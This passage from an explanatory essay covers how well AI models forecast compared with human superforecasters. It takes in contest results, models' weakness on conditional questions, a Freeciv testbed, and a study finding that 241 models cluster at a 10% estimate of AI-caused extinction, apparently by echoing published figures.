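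A later contest on Metaculus avoids this problem, because its human forecasters answered the same questions as the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is easily small enough to be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, called them close. (De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

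Many of the leading forecasting systems are specialised and combine several models, whereas AIRO uses general-purpose models. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general-purpose models were about six months behind the leading systems. If so, they would be good at forecasting the next month's news, but AIRO uses them for harder questions.

When the institute tested AI models in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess whether the models were better or worse than an average intelligent person, and were preparing a new test. Until its results are known, the factor of 1.42 deserves less trust than the headline figures.

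If the models become good at conditional questions, they could handle trees too large for people. The four events in the institute's conditional tree made 16 combinations. Ten events would make 1,024, which would exhaust any human panel but add only a little to the cost of running a model. With enough relevant events in the tree, a forecaster could change one, such as the speed of AI, while holding the others fixed, and so get closer to its actual effect. To find out whether AI models can do this, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes.

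AI models have no more of a track record than superforecasters do on questions about 2050 or 2100, and they may depend heavily on what people have already written. Good Judgment pointed out that when researchers showed an earlier model, GPT-4.5, the prices on prediction markets, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Relying on market prices may do little harm on a question about interest rates, where they are very informative. On human extinction, the nearest equivalent is the published estimates that a model has read, many of them from the exercises described above.

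In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models, without web access, a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concluded that the models' answers were probably not independent judgements, and that models may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

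Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, as one would expect if they were mostly recalling a number. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Greater capability might explain the increase, but price is a rough measure of capability, and the expensive models may have been trained differently.

AIRO's models can search the web, so they may find the LEAP experts' forecasts while preparing their own. They evidently don't just copy those forecasts, since the models' median for 2050 is three times as high. They could still be averaging a wider range of published opinion, which includes a 25% estimate of disaster from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding the published estimates from a model's training and checking whether its forecast is still similar.
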